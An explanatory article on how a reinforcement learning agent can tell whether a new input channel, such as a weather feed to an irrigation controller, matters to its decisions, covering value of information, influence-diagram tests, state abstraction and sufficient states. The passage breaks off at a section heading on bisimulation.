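# How a learning agent can tell whether a new information channel matters to its goals

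## What it means for a learning agent to gain a new information channel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives some input, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore contrast this with supervised learning, where a program studies examples with the right answers attached. The agent learns what reward its action brought and what situation followed, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

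A learning agent's designers decide what it can sense, and they often change it. When an engineer fits another instrument or a supplier offers another stream of data, the agent's input gains a channel, meaning one sensed quantity such as a temperature or a rain forecast. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an example in which an agent had to steer a spacecraft to inspect a set of points. While looking for a good baseline, the designers kept adding sensors, including a running count of the points inspected, the angle of the Sun and an arrow towards the nearest cluster of uninspected points. They never removed a sensor, and they only later compared set-ups that were identical except for their sensors.

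Designers would not have to sort a learning agent's inputs if the agent could do it itself. To do this, the agent must determine whether each new channel matters to what it is rewarded for.

### An irrigation controller and its weather feed

Suppose a controller irrigates one field. Each morning it either waters or skips. Its only sensor is a probe that measures soil moisture. By the next morning it receives a reward, which is positive if the soil stayed within the range that suits the crop and negative if the soil became too dry or too wet. A positive reward is larger the less water the controller used. After some months, the owner connects a weather feed.

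The example is simple but realistic. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023) describes a controller whose reward has this same form. Its inputs include rain and evapotranspiration (the water that soil and leaves lose to the air) for the current day and the next. The irrigation scheduler in *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025) uses soil moisture and daily forecasts of the same two quantities to choose which days to irrigate. In *Mimir* (2026), a study of irrigation agents built on language models, the agent makes one decision every 24 hours from a week of past readings.

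The *state* is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next. A textbook page, *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, illustrates this with a small game in which monsters appear at random and injure the player. The state includes the player's position, the prize's position and whether the player is already injured, but not the monsters, because having just seen one gives no clue to where the next will appear.

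An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. The controller originally observed only the soil moisture, $m$. With the feed, it observes a pair, $(m, w)$, where $w$ is the weather reading. The feed changes the observation but not the state. The weather was already part of the state, since rain fell on the field before the owner paid for a forecast. It is an *exogenous variable*, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect how it evolves.

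Researchers usually write the whole task down as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, for instance "water whenever the probe reads below 20 percent". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

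$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten days off counts for about a third of the same reward today. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given starting point. The version that matters most here starts from a state and an action, and assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

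An agent that had these values would only need to compare the value of watering with the value of skipping each morning and choose the action with the higher value. A learning agent starts without these values and without $T$ and $R$, so it has to estimate what it needs from experience.

### What the feed might turn out to be

Suppose the supplier has made a mistake and the feed comes from a weather station on another continent. The feed is then noise, unconnected to the soil, the crop or the reward. A channel like this, which is in the input but irrelevant to the task, is called a *distractor*.

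Or suppose the feed carries a satellite estimate of soil moisture that always agrees with the probe. The estimate is accurate and measures the right quantity, but it adds no information. Its arrival also changes the relevance of the probe. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy-irrelevant when an agent can act optimally while ignoring it. If a variable that matters is duplicated, the agent can ignore either copy, but it cannot ignore both. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) distinguishes two degrees of relevance that cover this case. An input is strongly relevant if a predictor that has all the other inputs still loses accuracy without it. An input is weakly relevant if it fails that test but would improve accuracy when added to some subset of the others. Adding the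 satellite estimate therefore changes the probe from strongly to weakly relevant, even though the probe itself is unchanged.

A third possibility is a hail warning. Hail bruises the crop, and the reward falls by the same amount whether the controller watered or skipped. (Assume that the ice melts into too little water to matter.) The warning is *reward-predictive*: a controller that reads it can forecast its own bad days. But the value of each action then has the form

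$$Q^*(m,w,a) = f(m,a) + g(w),$$

and since $g(w)$ is the same for watering and for skipping, it drops out of the comparison. The best action with the warning is the best action without it.

A rain forecast, by contrast, can change which action is best. On a morning when the soil is fairly dry, watering is right if the sky will stay clear but wasteful if heavy rain is coming. This makes the forecast channel *decision-relevant*, meaning that an agent that observes it can achieve a higher return.

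Last, the feed might report air pressure. Crops aren't affected by air pressure over the range that weather produces, and it isn't part of the reward function. Pressure matters only because a fall in it often comes before rain, which wets the soil. If the controller has no rain forecast, a barometer reading is a crude substitute and may well change what the controller should do. The reading adds nothing once the controller has a perfect forecast. This case therefore overlaps with the others, and which of them it resembles depends on what else the agent can observe.

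### Why the agent cannot simply look and see

A person who knows about rain can quickly sort these cases, but the controller has only its records of readings, actions and rewards, which are poor evidence in several ways.

Rewards can come days after the decisions that caused them. If the controller skips watering on Monday, the soil may not become too dry until Thursday, and by then the controller has made three more decisions. Working out which decision caused the penalty is the credit assignment problem. The effect of Monday's choice also depends on Tuesday's, since skipping a morning does no harm if the controller waters the next day. So when a new channel's readings correlate with rewards, it is not obvious which decision the channel should have informed.

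Rewards are also noisy. The same action at the same moisture level gives different results on different days, so the controller's value estimates vary around the true values. Jong and Stone describe how this noise can mislead a test of relevance. When two actions are equally good, noise can make either one's estimate higher, and the higher one may differ between readings of a channel. The channel then seems to change the best action even though it doesn't.

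An agent's past behaviour can also hide whether a channel matters. Suppose a controller has watered every morning for a year. On rainy days the soil became waterlogged and its reward fell. In its records, the rain forecast and the hail warning look the same, because both coincide with bad days. Skipping watering would have helped on the rainy days but not on the hail days, and the records can't show this because they contain no skipped mornings. To find out, the controller must replace its usual action with one it has less data about, which may harm the crop.

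Behaviour can also mislead in a subtler way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze with a green exit and a purple one, where a coloured signal at the start shows which exit holds the reward. An agent that has learned to go up on green and down on purple soon no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer the colour from its position. This works only while the agent keeps to its usual paths. If something pushes it from the upper path to the lower, its position indicates the wrong exit. The agent's records wouldn't show this, so anyone who studied them would conclude that the signal is dispensable once the agent has set off. Suau and colleagues call this problem *policy confounding*. A confounder is a hidden common cause that makes two quantities move together although neither affects the other. The policy plays a similar role in the maze because it links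 the agent's position to the signal.

Even with plentiful and varied data, an agent that examines channels one at a time can miss one that is informative only in combination with another. John and colleagues illustrate this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If each input is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the other, then either input alone gives no information about the result, but the two together determine it. A weather feed could behave this way if one channel sent a 0 or a 1 and another indicated whether 1 meant "rain" or "dry" that day.

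Milder forms, in which a channel matters only in some situations, are common. The rain forecast doesn't affect the decision when the soil is already soaked, because skipping watering is then right in any weather. In the simulated taxi task that Jong and Stone use, the passenger's destination makes no difference until the passenger is in the car. Such a channel can seem to matter little when its value is averaged over all situations.

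Some channels matter on very few days. Suppose a storm warning changes the right decision on three mornings a year. If those mornings are equally likely to fall at any time of year, a month's trial has a nearly four in five chance of missing all of them, in which case the warning will look like noise.

### Keeping too much and keeping too little

The controller can go wrong when it has either "too much sensory data" or "too little sensory data". McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* uses these terms and presents a learning algorithm meant to handle both conditions.

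Keeping a useless channel slows learning. If the controller stores its estimates in a table, ten levels of soil moisture and two actions give it 20 values to learn. Adding a channel with five possible readings raises that to 100, and each entry gets, on average, a fifth of the experience it had before. If the channel is noise, the controller is learning the same 20 values five times over. Another channel of the same size brings the table to 500 entries. A neural network can generalise from one reading to another instead of keeping a table, but it must still learn from data to ignore an irrelevant input. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) complained that most of the detail in a full description of the world is irrelevant to the task and only burdens the system.

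A useless channel can waste an agent's time or, worse, mislead it. John and colleagues describe a program that looks for the smallest set of facts that determines a patient's diagnosis. It picks the social security number, which uniquely identifies every past patient but doesn't help diagnose a new one. The controller could make the same mistake with a date stamp in the weather feed.

The opposite mistake is to drop a channel that the agent needs. Without the forecast, a dry field before a storm and a dry field before a heatwave produce the same observation. Whitehead and Ballard used the term *perceptual aliasing* for different states that look the same to the agent. The controller can only learn an average of the two situations, weighted by how often each occurs, so whatever it does on a dry morning will be wrong for one of them. The observation also stops being Markov, because what happens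 next depends on information it omits.

In the simple table, a needless split only slows learning if the controller keeps trying both actions under every reading. The duplicate entries eventually converge on the same values. By contrast, more data does not fix aliasing, since another thousand dry days would be as ambiguous as the first thousand. Keeping every distinction can still be impractical, because a real field provides only one morning of data a day and convergence can take decades.

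Whitehead and Ballard also saw that the problem is circular. To learn a task, an agent must accurately represent the features of the world that matter to the task, but to know which features matter, it must already know how to solve the task. Every method for judging a new channel needs a starting point that avoids this circularity, and researchers have chosen different ones.

Some researchers consider a channel relevant if observing it changes the best action often enough to raise the achievable return, and they call the size of that gain the channel's *value of information*. Others consider a channel relevant if it helps to forecast present or future reward, directly or through other variables. The hail warning counts under this definition. Others test whether a variable is *controllable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change its future distribution. The weather fails this test no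 matter how useful the forecast is. Many systems apply no separate test and feed every channel to the learner, so that training determines how much weight each one gets. Some researchers would start with prior knowledge, because people already knew that rain waters crops before the controller took any readings.

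## Relevance as a change in the best decision

A rain forecast helps the irrigation controller because the controller will sometimes skip a watering it would otherwise have done. On the decision-theoretic view, a channel whose readings never change the best action is irrelevant, even if it is accurate and predicts the reward well.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the soil is fairly dry, rain falls on 40 percent of such mornings, and the reward depends on the action and the weather as shown in Table A. For now, we also assume that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow.

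Table A: rain changes the best action

| | Dry day | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 4 |
| Skip | 0 | 10 |

Without the feed, watering earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 on average and skipping earns 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the controller should always water. If it knew the weather in advance, it would water on dry days and skip on rainy ones, which earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. Knowing the weather is therefore worth 7.6 − 5.2 = 2.4 a morning. In general, the value of information of a channel $X$ is

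$$\text{VoI}(X) = \max_{\pi(o,x)} \mathbb{E}[G] \;-\; \max_{\pi(o)} \mathbb{E}[G],$$

where $o$ stands for what the agent already observes, $x$ for the new reading and $G$ for the return. The policy on the left may use both $o$ and $x$, while the policy on the right may use only $o$.

Ronald Howard set out this measure in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He wanted an alternative to Claude Shannon's information theory, which works from probabilities alone. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper were equally likely, news of either would carry the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. Howard's measure also takes account of what the news is worth to someone with a decision to make.

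Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose one is right 80 percent of the time on both rainy and dry days. On 32 percent of mornings (0.4 × 0.8), it correctly predicts rain, and the controller skips watering and earns 10 instead of 4. On 12 percent (0.6 × 0.2), it wrongly predicts rain, and the controller skips watering and earns 0 instead of 6. On the other mornings, the controller waters, as it would have without the forecast. The net gain is 0.32 × 6 − 0.12 × 6 = 1.2, which brings the average to 6.4.

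At 60 percent accuracy, the forecast carries information but has no value to the controller. A prediction of rain raises the chance of rain from 40 percent to 50 percent, but skipping is better than watering only when that chance is above 50 percent, so the controller has no reason to change its action.

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who reveals a quantity without error, which sets a ceiling on what any real source could be worth. By this reasoning, the owner of the field should never pay more than 2.4 a morning for any weather data. Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, although the rival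 bid has only twice the range. The rival bid is worth more to know because the company can do more with it. It can bid just under its rival, or stay out if the price is too low.

Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains, so the values of channels don't simply add up. In the extreme case, exclusive-or, each input is worthless alone but the pair may be worth a great deal.

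Now suppose the rewards are those in Table B.

Table B: rain changes the reward but not the best action

| | Dry day | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 8 |
| Skip | 3 | 5 |

Rain adds 2 to the reward whatever the controller does. Watering earns 3 more than not watering in either weather, so the controller waters every day and earns 6.8 on average, with or without the feed. The value of the feed is zero, even though a controller that had it could predict its reward exactly. The hail warning is another such case.

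Rain can also be irrelevant even if it changes how much watering helps. If skipping earned 7 instead of 5 on rainy days, the advantage of watering would shrink from 3 to 1, but watering would still be the better choice.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker

Value of information is never negative, because a controller with the feed can always ignore it. Every policy that was available before is still available, so the best one can't be worse. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, give the proof in one line:

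$$\sum_x p(x)\max_a u(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x p(x)\,u(a,x).$$

On the left, the agent chooses the best action for each reading and then averages over readings, while on the right it must choose one action for all readings.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. If someone could reproduce one source by adding random errors to another, the first is a garbled copy of the second, and the second is worth at least as much in every decision problem. The 80 percent forecast is a garbled copy of the true weather, and a blank screen is a garbled copy of the forecast.

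Philosophers know the basic result as Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. It holds that an agent who is coherent in the sense of Leonard Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The guarantee holds only on average, so a single reading can still do harm. The controller loses 6 on mornings when the 80 percent forecast wrongly predicts rain. In a 1967 sequel, also in Howard and Matheson, Howard calculated that knowing the rival bid would leave the company worse off one time in sixteen.

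Good's theorem also depends on assumptions that can fail. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and lists the proof's assumptions, including that the evidence is free and that collecting it does not alter the events on which the decision depends. A moisture probe that leaked water into the soil would violate the second assumption. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30 and 60 percent.

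A learning controller fails a more basic requirement, because it has only estimates of the probabilities and rewards. Suppose that under Table A it has tried each action on 20 mornings and now prefers the one with the higher average reward. It will wrongly prefer skipping about 14 percent of the time. If we add a useless channel that reads 0 or 1 at random, and the controller keeps separate averages for each reading, each average covers only 10 mornings and the chance of a wrong preference rises to about 22 percent. With five possible readings, each average covers four mornings and the chance rises to about 30 percent. The controller does worse because it hasn't yet learned to ignore the channel, as an ideal agent would.

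Fang and Liu (2026), in *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments*, measured the same effect on simulated patients. Three measurements determined which of three treatments was best. In one set of simulations, with 500 patients and 10 measurements each, the learned rule chose the wrong treatment 10.6 percent of the time. With 50 measurements the error rate was 21.6 percent, and doubling the number of patients only reduced it to 15.4 percent. A version of the method that penalised the use of each measurement had an error rate of 9.5 percent with 50 measurements and 500 patients. The extra measurements therefore did much less harm when the learner had a way to discard them.

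### Ruling out channels from a diagram

Calculating a channel's value takes numbers, but an analyst can rule out some channels without them. An *influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem with three kinds of node: chance nodes for uncertain quantities, decision nodes, and utility nodes for rewards. An arrow from a chance node to a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the agent sees that quantity before it decides.

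The graphical test for value of information, which Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000, consists of deleting links that cannot carry anything useful. The link from a channel $X$ to a decision $D$ is *nonrequisite* if

$$X \perp U(D) \mid \mathrm{Fa}(D)\setminus\{X\}.$$

Here $U(D)$ is the set of rewards that $D$ can affect, and $\mathrm{Fa}(D)$ is $D$ together with everything the agent observes when making it. The condition means that once the agent knows its decision and its other observations, $X$ gives no further information about those rewards. The analyst checks this by tracing paths through the diagram. A known quantity blocks a path if it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path unless the agent knows that effect or something that follows from it.

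For example, the barometer's link is nonrequisite if the controller already knows whether it will rain, because that knowledge blocks the only path from pressure to reward.

The analyst deletes such links one at a time, because one deletion can make another possible. Suppose that each evening the controller sees the forecast and stores a note, and each morning it sees the note and the same forecast before deciding whether to water. The note adds nothing to the forecast in the morning, so the analyst can delete the link from the note to the morning decision. The note can then no longer carry the forecast through to the morning, so the analyst can also delete the link from the forecast to the evening decision. The final diagram is the same whatever the order of deletion.

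Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the test is *sound*, meaning that if it deletes a link, the channel has zero value under every set of probabilities and rewards that fits the diagram. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that the test is also *complete* for chance nodes, meaning that if a link survives, at least one such set gives the channel a positive value. In their simplest example, $X$ is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches the coin. The agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so the channel's value is 0.5.

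Completeness does not guarantee that a channel has value whenever its link survives. Tables A and B have the same diagram, in which weather and action both affect the reward. The weather link survives in both, yet the feed is worth 2.4 in one and nothing in the other. Provided the diagram is right, a deleted link shows that the feed has no value, but if the link survives, someone still has to find out the numbers to know whether the feed has any.

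The completeness proof covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can work out its best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition, but a controller that acts on today's readings alone may not. The theory for insoluble diagrams is unfinished. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proved that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary and left the others open.

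### Testing whether the best policy can ignore a variable

Most learning agents have no diagram, only the values they have learned. Jong and Stone work from those. They divide the state into variables $X$ that the agent keeps and variables $Y$ that it might do without. $Y$ is *policy irrelevant* at a state $s$ if a single action is best under every setting of $Y$:

$$\exists a\;\; \forall s' \in [s]_X\;\; \forall a' : \quad Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a'),$$

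where $[s]_X$ is the set of states that agree with $s$ on $X$. In Table B the weather is policy irrelevant, because watering is best in both columns. In Table A it isn't. A variable that is policy irrelevant in every state has zero value of information.

Since a learner's estimates of $Q^*$ are noisy, Jong and Stone repeat the learning. In a toy task with four states, they ran Q-learning, an algorithm that adjusts its estimate of $Q^*$ after every step, 25 separate times. They then compared actions with the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, a standard way of judging from paired samples whether one quantity tends to exceed another. For each state $s'$ and each pair of actions, the test gives a number $p_{s',a,a'}$ that tends towards 0 if $a$ is really worse than $a'$. They combine these into one score:

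$$p = \max_a \min_{s' \in [s]_X} \min_{a' \ne a} p_{s',a,a'}.$$

Each action gets the score of its worst comparison, and $p$ is the best of these scores. If $p$ is below 0.05, the conclusion is that $Y$ matters. The values of $p$ were 0.37 and 0.73 for the dispensable variable, and 0.001 or less for the necessary one.

The test treats a variable as irrelevant until the data show otherwise, so with too few runs an agent could drop one it needs. Jong and Stone found that scores for relevant variables fell orders of magnitude below the threshold, but their learners had plenty of experience. For cases where experience is hard to get, they offer an alternative that needs less data but more computing. A program uses the records of one run to estimate the probability of each possible transition function. It then draws many complete MDPs from that distribution, solves them all and counts how often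 each action is best.

In the simulated taxi task, the signed-ranks test correctly found that the passenger's destination matters only during the ride. Because checking every set of variables in every state would have taken far too long, Jong and Stone tested only the states that a trained taxi passed through on 20 trips and used a rule-learning program to extend the results to the rest. One of the resulting rules was too broad. It treated the taxi's north-south position as irrelevant whenever the taxi was carrying a passenger in the rightmost column, but that position matters if the passenger is going to the top right corner.

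### Why preserving the best policy is not enough for learning

An agent can fail to learn the best policy after dropping a variable, even if it knows for certain that the variable is policy irrelevant. Jong and Stone's toy task shows how, and can be adapted to the field as a two-day task. On Monday, watering earns 0 and leaves the soil moist, while skipping earns 1 for the water saved and leaves the soil dry. On Tuesday, either action earns 3 if the soil is moist. If it is dry, watering earns 1 and skipping earns 0. Watering is a best action on Tuesday either way, so soil moisture is policy irrelevant. The best plan is to water on both days, for a total of 3. Skipping on Monday leads to a total of at most 2.

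Without soil moisture in the input, the two possible Tuesdays become a single state, and the controller gives it a single value $V$, between 1 and 3. On Monday the controller compares $0 + V$ for watering with $1 + V$ for skipping. Whatever $V$ is, skipping looks better by exactly 1. The controller learns to skip and ends up with 2, and more data won't correct the mistake. Singh and Jaakkola proved that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning on merged states converges to the solution of a different MDP, whose transitions and payoffs are long-run averages over the states in each merged group.

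The controller needs a moisture reading to learn the best policy from values, but not to follow that policy. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman worked out which ways of merging states are safe, and they restate their results for five kinds of merger in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

| States merge only if they share | Result of Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Converges to an optimal policy |
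| The value of every action under every policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under optimal behaviour | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Values may never settle, but the actions they favour are optimal |
| The best action | Can converge to a worse policy |

An agent is safe under the top row if it keeps a sufficient state, meaning variables that predict both the reward and their own next values. The moist and dry Tuesdays have the same best action, but the value of that action differs, so an agent would merge them only under the bottom row. Walsh and colleagues add that an agent may still do well with such a merger if it searches among policies directly instead of learning values.

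The trap also requires an earlier action that changes the dropped variable. If each day's weather is independent of the weather before, dropping a policy-irrelevant weather channel is safe, because nothing the controller does on Monday can improve Tuesday's weather. Dropping a soil moisture channel can be unsafe, because Monday's watering affects Tuesday's soil moisture.

Jong and Stone guard against the trap with temporal abstraction. They hide the supposedly irrelevant variable only while the agent is running an *option*, a course of action that it selects like a single action but that runs for several steps. The rest of the time, the agent sees the full state and chooses between options and ordinary actions. If hiding the variable leads to poor results in some states, the agent learns not to select that option there, as it would with any other bad action. Each option also has a 1 percent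 chance of ending at every step, so the agent can't get stuck in a bad one. On larger taxi maps with new obstacles, agents with these options reached an optimal policy much sooner than agents without them, even though they had more values to estimate.

### Predictive and prescriptive variables

Statisticians have faced a similar problem in designing rules for choosing medical treatments. Gunter, Zhu and Murphy (2011) point out in *Variable Selection for Qualitative Interactions* that the usual methods for choosing variables aim to predict a patient's response, so they tend to miss variables that add little to the prediction but matter a great deal to the choice of treatment. They distinguish *predictive* variables, which improve the prediction, from *prescriptive* ones, which help to choose the treatment. A prescriptive variable must have a *qualitative interaction* with treatment, meaning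 that which treatment is best depends on the variable's value.

Screening channels by their correlation with reward can discard a useful channel and keep a useless one. Suppose the controller has watered on five mornings out of six, regardless of the weather. Under Table A, its average reward on dry mornings is 5/6 × 6 = 5. On rainy mornings it is 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 10, which is also 5. The weather is uncorrelated with the reward, so an engineer who screened by correlation would discard a feed worth 2.4 a morning. Under Table B, the average reward is 2 higher on rainy mornings than on dry ones, so the same engineer would keep a feed worth nothing. To avoid both errors, the engineer would have to estimate how the effect of watering differs between rainy and dry mornings.

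### Paying for each reading

If readings cost money, the agent should subtract their price from their value, which gives what Poh and Horvitz call the net value of information. Under Table A, the 80 percent forecast is worth buying at any price below 1.2 a morning. The right choice can also vary from day to day, since the forecast isn't worth paying for on a morning when the soil is already soaked.

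Buying a reading is then one more decision for the agent. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2008) gives the example of a friend who decides whether to buy a weather report and then whether to take an umbrella. With the paper's numbers, the friend should buy the report, then take the umbrella only if it forecasts rain.

Koseoglu, Kunduracioglu and Özçelikkale (2021), in *Learning to Observe with Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn what to buy while they learned the task. In one form of the method, the agent's reward at each step is

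$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda \sum_i c_i(\beta^i_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward, $\beta^i_t$ is the noise level that the agent chooses for reading $i$, $c_i$ is a cost that falls as the noise rises, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts.

One of the tasks was the mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. When the agent could only take perfect readings or none, it skipped about half of them and still got an average return of 94, the same as with every reading. In a pole-balancing task, skipping readings lowered the average return slightly, from 494 to 472. When the mountain car agent could choose the noise level instead, it took its most accurate readings near the top of the first hill, where it had to determine whether it had climbed far enough to turn round. Koseoglu and colleagues caution that other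 ways of observing give about the same return, so the agent's choices are not a definitive ranking of which readings matter.

### The objection that the agent must already have solved the task

The definition of value of information contains two maximisations over policies, one with the channel and one without it. An agent therefore seems to need the best policy for each case to calculate the value, but an agent that had both policies could just use the better one.

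Jong and Stone accept that discovering this kind of structure tends to take longer than learning the best policy, and Walsh and colleagues call the discovery times "admittedly daunting". In the taxi task, Jong and Stone used 25 runs of about 75,000 steps each. The irrigation controller, making one decision each morning, would need about 5,000 years to gather as much experience as those 25 runs provided.

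One reply is to do the work once and reuse the result. In a talk on their method, Jong and Stone proposed discovering what is irrelevant in easy tasks and transferring the findings to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues proposed solving a sample of tasks and keeping every variable that mattered in any of them. A weather company could do this with a few simulated fields and share the result with all its customers. This works less well the more a customer's field differs from the simulated ones. Walsh and colleagues warn that if the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the chosen variables may not be enough to find the best policy.

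Another reply is that the agent rarely needs an exact answer. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact methods cannot merge any situations in environments where no two are exactly alike. They study merging situations that are nearly alike, which reduces the agent's return by a bounded amount. An approximate answer can also be enough for the owner of the field, who in practice needs to know only whether the forecast is worth more than its price.

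Sometimes an analyst only needs to rank information channels by value, and can do so from a diagram without any numbers. Poh and Horvitz prove that knowing $X$ is worth at least as much as knowing $Y$ if knowing $X$ would block every path from $Y$ to the reward and the agent's decision affects neither of them. Perfect knowledge of rain is therefore worth at least as much as a barometer reading, whatever the payoffs. In one of their examples, a diagram with seven uncertain quantities yields four such comparisons. The owner can use the ranking to decide which instrument to consider first, but not whether either is worth buying.

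If someone has already solved a model of the task, finding the value of a new observation can take little extra work. Bhattacharjya and Shachter compute it from the derivatives of the solved model, without solving the model again. For a single decision, the derivatives give each outcome's contribution to each action's expected reward. In Table A, watering gets 3.6 from dry days and 1.6 from rain, while skipping gets 0 from dry days and 4 from rain. Taking the larger contribution for each kind of weather gives 3.6 + 4 = 7.6, the return with perfect knowledge. A model with several decisions in sequence needs a modified calculation.

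The controller can judge the weather feed by starting from the policy $\pi_0$ it already has. Suppose $\pi_0$ is the best policy that doesn't use the feed, and let $Q^{\pi_0}(m,w,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ today, at moisture $m$ and weather reading $w$, and following $\pi_0$ from tomorrow on. If another action has a higher $Q^{\pi_0}$ than the usual one at some combination of $m$ and $w$ that the controller actually meets, the controller can gain by switching actions there, so the channel has positive value. Otherwise, $\pi_0$ is already optimal for an agent that sees the weather, and the channel is worth nothing. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about MDPs, as long as $m$ and $w$ together make up the full state.

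To apply this check, the controller only has to evaluate one existing policy, which is much easier than finding the best policy for a new set of inputs. The check gives a yes or no answer and only a lower limit on the size of the gain. It also requires data on actions that the controller doesn't normally take. If the controller has always watered, its records lack the value of 10 for skipping in the rain, the entry in Table A that makes the forecast worth having.

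## Relevance as predicting reward, directly or through other variables

An agent can learn to predict its rewards before it knows how to act well. Some researchers therefore judge a channel by what it helps predict. On this view, the agent keeps every variable that helps predict the reward, then every variable that helps predict those variables, and continues until it finds nothing new.

Suppose the weather feed carries a forecast of today's rain, a hail warning for today, the air pressure and the temperature in a distant city. Today's reward depends on soil moisture, rain and hail, so the controller keeps all three. It then looks for variables that predict tomorrow's values of those three. Tomorrow's moisture depends on today's moisture, today's rain and whether the controller waters. Tomorrow's rain and hail depend on today's air pressure, so the controller keeps pressure too, although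 pressure has no effect on today's reward. Tomorrow's pressure depends only on today's, so the search ends there. The controller drops the distant temperature because it doesn't predict any of the variables kept, even though it is easy to predict from its own past.

Pressure is useful here because the controller can delay watering. If falling pressure means rain is likely tomorrow, the controller can leave a slightly dry field unwatered for a day.

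### Why the best policy needs nothing else

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, define where this search should end. Let $S_t$ be the values of all the variables at time $t$, $S_{t,G}$ the values of those in a chosen set $G$, and $S_{t,G^c}$ the values of the rest. The set $G$ is a *sufficient state* if, at every time step,

$$\mathbb{E}(R_t \mid S_t, A_t) = \mathbb{E}(R_t \mid S_{t,G}, A_t) \quad\text{and}\quad S_{t+1,G} \perp S_{t,G^c} \mid (S_{t,G}, A_t).$$

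The equation means that, for any action, the variables in $G$ predict the average reward as accurately as all the variables together do. The independence condition means that the other variables don't improve predictions of $G$'s next values from its current ones. A *minimal sufficient state* is a sufficient state with as few variables as possible.

An optimal policy can ignore everything outside a sufficient state. To see why, imagine an agent that knows the whole MDP and calculates its optimal values by value iteration. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly computes

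$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_n(s') \Big].$$

On the first pass only the reward counts, and the average reward depends only on $G$, so $V_1$ does too. The second pass also uses the average of $V_1$ over tomorrow's states, which depends only on tomorrow's values of the variables in $G$. Today's values of those variables and the action are enough to predict tomorrow's. So $V_2$ also depends only on $G$, as does the result of every later pass. In the limit, states that agree on $G$ have the same value for every action and therefore share a best action.

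Ma and colleagues also prove that the variables in a sufficient state form an MDP by themselves, so an engineer can pass them to any standard learning algorithm. This rules out the trap in the two-day watering task, where a sufficient state must include soil moisture because moisture affects Tuesday's reward.

A minimal sufficient state always exists because the full set of variables is sufficient, but there can be more than one. For example, if a satellite estimate always agrees with the soil probe, a minimal set can contain either of them. Ma and colleagues show that the minimal set is unique if every combination of values has some chance of following every other, a condition that fails when two sensors always agree.

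### Bisimulation and the distance between states

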